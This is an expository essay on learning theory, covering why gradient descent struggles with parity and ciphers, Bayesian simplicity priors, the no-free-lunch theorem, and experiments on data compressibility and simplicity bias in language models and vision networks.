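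A small network with ten hidden ReLU neurons, numbered 0 to 9, can compute this function. Neuron j adds up the ten secret bits and subtracts j. With output weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on, the total is 0 when the sum of the bits is even and 1 when it is odd. Subtracting a half from this total makes the sign of the output give the label. The network has 1,021 weights and biases.

Just 64 random examples are almost certainly enough to identify the group. Each wrong group agrees with all 64 with probability 2^−64, so the chance that any of the 17.3 trillion wrong groups does is about one in a million.

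A Bayesian learner with the ten-neuron network would need more examples, but not an absurd number. Suppose its prior draws every weight and bias uniformly between −10 and 10. Each can be off by 0.00025 without changing any label, so specifying them precisely enough takes 15.3 bits per number, or about 15,600 bits in total. The parity function therefore has a prior probability of at least 2^−15,600. If the learner always predicts the more probable label, each mistake rules out functions that hold at least half of the remaining probability. It can therefore make at most 15,600 mistakes however long it runs, whereas random guessing would make about 50,000 on the first 100,000 examples.

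Gradient descent gets much less out of the same examples. Code the labels y as +1 and −1, and let the loss be the average of (f − y)². Write g for the rate at which the network's output changes with one particular weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is then

2 × average(f g) − 2 × average(y g).

The labels appear only in the second average, which is proportional to the correlation between y and g. Each step of gradient descent therefore depends on the target only through one correlation per weight.

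For parity, almost all of these correlations are close to zero. The parities of two different groups of bits have exactly zero correlation, because flipping a bit that belongs to only one group changes the sign of their product, so the products cancel in pairs across the inputs. Therefore, if we scale g so that its average square is 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to 1, and g can have a correlation of size c or more with at most 1/c² of them.

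The count for the ten-neuron network runs as follows:

- With 100,000 examples, random noise in an average is about 1/√100,000, or 0.003, so smaller correlations are hard to detect.
- One weight can have a correlation that large with at most 100,000 of the possible targets.
- All 1,021 weights together cover at most about 102 million targets.
- There are 17.3 trillion targets, so at most one in 170,000 gives a detectable signal at a given step.

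For all the others, the gradient looks almost the same as it would if the labels were coin tosses. Checking smaller groups first doesn't help, because all 2.1 trillion groups of one to nine bits have zero correlation with the label. A learner that has found nine of the ten secret bits predicts the label no better than one that has found none. Further gradient steps create new correlations, so a long enough run with enough data can succeed, and networks can learn parities of a few bits. For example, the seven-bit network learned parity from 100 of its 128 rows.

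Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, prove a lower bound of this type for a version of SGD that changes one weight at a time and uses fresh examples at each step. When the secret group can be any subset of n bits, the number of steps required grows exponentially with n. They also trained ordinary transformers on ten-bit parity. With 200 examples of 100-bit inputs, a transformer of over a billion parameters fitted the training set perfectly but got 50.3 per cent of new inputs right. A smaller transformer, with 75.7 million parameters, stayed near chance even with 100,000 examples.

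A different method found the exact rule from the same 200 examples within five attempts. Singhal and colleagues showed GPT-5 half of the examples, asked it to write a short program, and checked the program on the other half. In a run whose reasoning they recorded, the model switched from simple guesses to linear algebra. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown group, so one can solve for the group directly. Hänni had used parity to make the same point, that a network has difficulty learning something a person could find by solving equations.

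None of this shows how much prior probability a large transformer assigns to parity. The transformer's failure could be partly due to its prior, since random networks rarely compute functions so sensitive to every relevant bit. For the ten-neuron network, we can separate the effect of the prior from that of gradient descent, because the prior is good enough for a Bayesian learner to succeed, yet gradient descent still has almost no signal to follow.

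### Solutions that training can reach

In their dialogue with Bushnaq, Vaintrob and Hänni treat parity as one case of a general limitation. Vaintrob argues that training finds the most efficient solution that is a small change from the network's current one, rather than the most efficient solution overall. A function can therefore occupy a large share of parameter space and still be unreachable by training, unless a "learning story" connects it to a typical starting point by steps that each bring some improvement. Hänni compares this to evolution, which has difficulty producing wheels even though the idea of a wheel is simple. He thinks that, for most networks and tasks, conditioning a prior on data and training by local steps are completely different learning algorithms.

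Vaintrob adds that a network can sometimes learn a function even when training can't reach a particular solution. A network that had first learned some language and logic could then learn parity in a reasonable time, but its implementation would be more elaborate than the unreachable one. He sees a milder form of this in networks that learn the multiplication tables of groups. According to Hänni's summary of that work, such a network seems to add up the outputs of many small circuits, each only slightly better than chance. Each new circuit helps a little, so training can acquire them one at a time. The result is more modular than the most compact solution.

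Bushnaq accepted the criticism, which also affects his conjecture that every short, fast program takes up a large share of a suitable network's parameter space. Even if someone proved the conjecture, the result would apply to Bayesian learners, and SGD would still fail to learn parity.

Furman makes a related point in the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*. Someone could write a pseudorandom function, such as the cipher in the scrambled network, into a network's weights by hand. The function therefore has some prior probability, and a Bayesian learner would eventually find it, but SGD "will basically never find" it. He thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account provides about 80 per cent of the explanation and the dynamics of training provide the rest.

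Gradient descent fails on ciphers and parities for different reasons, though. Parity has a fast solution, but that solution doesn't proceed by small improvements, so the failure is specific to methods like gradient descent. Nobody knows a fast solution of any kind for a good cipher. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5's programs did no better than the transformers on a task built from the cryptographic function SHA-256, getting 50.1 per cent correct on inputs of length 100.

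Photographs differ from both because a network can improve its predictions by learning only part of the solution. For example, a patch of fur makes "dog" more likely than "truck", even if the network can't yet recognise anything else. This may be why SGD and Bayesian sampling agree so well on image data. If so, their agreement depends on the tasks as well as the networks.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem forbids

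Some theorists have read the *no-free-lunch theorem* as a proof that no learner can be good in general. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs is exactly 50 per cent when averaged over all binary classification problems with equal weight, as in the example of the seven-bit tables. In another version, for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

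Both versions are true, but they rule out less than people often suppose. Giving all labellings equal weight is a strong assumption. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a sequence of one million 1s. If all sequences are equally probable, the next element is still as likely to be 0 as 1, so the theorem describes a world in which observed data give no information about unseen data.

A useful bias also requires only a tiny loss of accuracy on other tasks. Fewer than 2^40 of the 2^128 tables on seven bits have programs shorter than 40 bits. Suppose a learner raised its accuracy on all of them from 50 to 90 per cent. To keep the overall average at 50 per cent, its accuracy on the remaining tables would have to fall by about 10^−27 on average. The theorem therefore allows a learner to do well on every simple task, with a loss elsewhere that no experiment could detect, provided that the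 complex tasks hardly ever come up.

Goldblum and colleagues proved a version that makes the role of complexity explicit. Give n examples random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss on those examples of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂ 1/δ + c).

For 50,000 randomly labeled examples, ten classes and δ of one in a million, a classifier with a 10,000-bit program has a loss of at least 2.16, ignoring the constant c, compared with 2.30 for guessing. This holds even if one picks the classifier after seeing the labels. A much lower loss with a short program is therefore evidence that the labels were not random.

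### How simple real datasets are

Looking for such evidence does not require a neural network. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes. After they randomly shuffled the data, the same program compressed it only to 836.7 megabytes. For recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. The order of the data therefore contains regularities, but these files are inputs, and the premise is about the rule that connects inputs to labels.

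They used trained networks to compress the labels and got totals well below the length of a plain list. To keep the networks small, they allowed the weights to vary in only a few hundred to a few thousand directions and then rounded them. The totals include about 2.5 kilobytes (some 20,000 bits) of code for the architecture and the decoder, compared with the 166,000 bits needed to list the training labels of CIFAR-10.

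Goldblum and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on tabular data, which such networks weren't designed for. They took tables about subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel for each column of the table. The network generalised well, and the Occam bound with a prior of 2^−K(h) came close to its actual test error. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation to each other, so the network's assumptions about images can't have helped. They conclude that a general preference for simplicity accounts for almost all of the performance.

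The bound explains why a network that compresses this well generalises, but not why ordinary training should find one, since Goldblum and colleagues looked for compressible networks on purpose. A survey of published datasets will also overstate how simple tasks are in general, because people publish and reuse datasets on which some method works. A network used as a compressor would miss a rule like parity, so labels that follow that rule would appear incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can settle what real datasets are like.

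### Simple sequences and language models

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models have the same bias toward simplicity. They built number sequences from small formulas that combine 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The average probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with complexity, and larger versions of the model assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did.

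GPT-3 had read a great deal of text, so it could have learned this preference from data. To remove that possibility, Goldblum and colleagues generated binary sequences with GPT-2 models whose weights were still random. They defined complexity as the length of the shortest block that yields the sequence when repeated, so 0000… has complexity 1 and 0101… has complexity 2. For sequences of length 10, simple ones were exponentially more frequent. For sequences of length 100, they compared average complexities over 100,000 samples from each source:

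| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The difference between random weights and coin tosses is far too large to be due to chance, but it is only 0.36 on a scale of 100. Training GPT-2 Large lowered the average by more than 140 times as much. On this measure, nearly all of the trained model's preference for simple sequences comes from its training data. The small shift at length 100 is compatible with the strong preference at length 10, because complex sequences vastly outnumber simple ones at length 100. The measure detects only repetition, which is a small part of what a short program can express.

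### Why the standard must come from outside the model

If we called a task simple when it takes up a large share of the network's parameter space, "real tasks are simple" would mean that this network favours real tasks. That is close to the fact we wanted to explain, which is that the network does well on them. The claim would be true of the original network and false of the scrambled one, but it would not explain how they differ.

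An external standard lets us check the data separately from the network. Goldblum and colleagues' totals provide one because they include the 20,000 bits of code, just as the coding-theorem argument included the length of the map's description. If the totals left out the code, the scrambled network would appear to compress the coin-toss table r to almost nothing.

### Why architecture and augmentation still matter

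The choice of architecture makes a large difference to how well a network generalizes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10, the best convolutional network's test accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher than that of a network with one fully connected hidden layer, although both fitted the training set. We would expect architecture to matter little if generalization depended only on a preference for short programs and every network had that preference.

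Differences in program length can't easily explain this gap. Goldblum and colleagues mention a strong vision model that takes only 280 characters of code, or 2,240 bits, in a standard deep-learning library. A learner that really weighted programs by 2^−length, in a language with that library built in, could find the architecture. Doing so would add at most 2,240 bits to its total loss over 50,000 labels, or 0.045 bits per label, while guessing loses 3.32 bits per label. A fully connected network evidently doesn't find it. As in the copying task, it has to learn the same rule separately for every position.

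Data augmentation also suggests that real networks lack a strong preference for short programs. Cropped or shifted copies of a training image add only the information that moving the object doesn't change its label. That rule takes very little code, so a learner with a strong preference for short programs would need little help to adopt it. Augmentation improves real networks because their bias doesn't supply the rule, or supplies it too weakly for the amount of data.

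Goldblum and colleagues reply that one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can replace many specialised ones. They combined a small convolutional network (GoogLeNet) with a larger vision transformer (ViT) and penalised reliance on the transformer.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.84% | 75.16% | 69.78% |
| ViT | 72.02% | 48.14% | 81.07% |
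| Both, with the penalty | 93.86% | 71.99% | 81.09% |

The combination matched the better of the two networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and lost about three points on CIFAR-100. So a single learner can serve both small and large datasets. But "simple" in this experiment means "expressible by GoogLeNet". That standard depends on the model, and it worked here because GoogLeNet already suits small sets of images.
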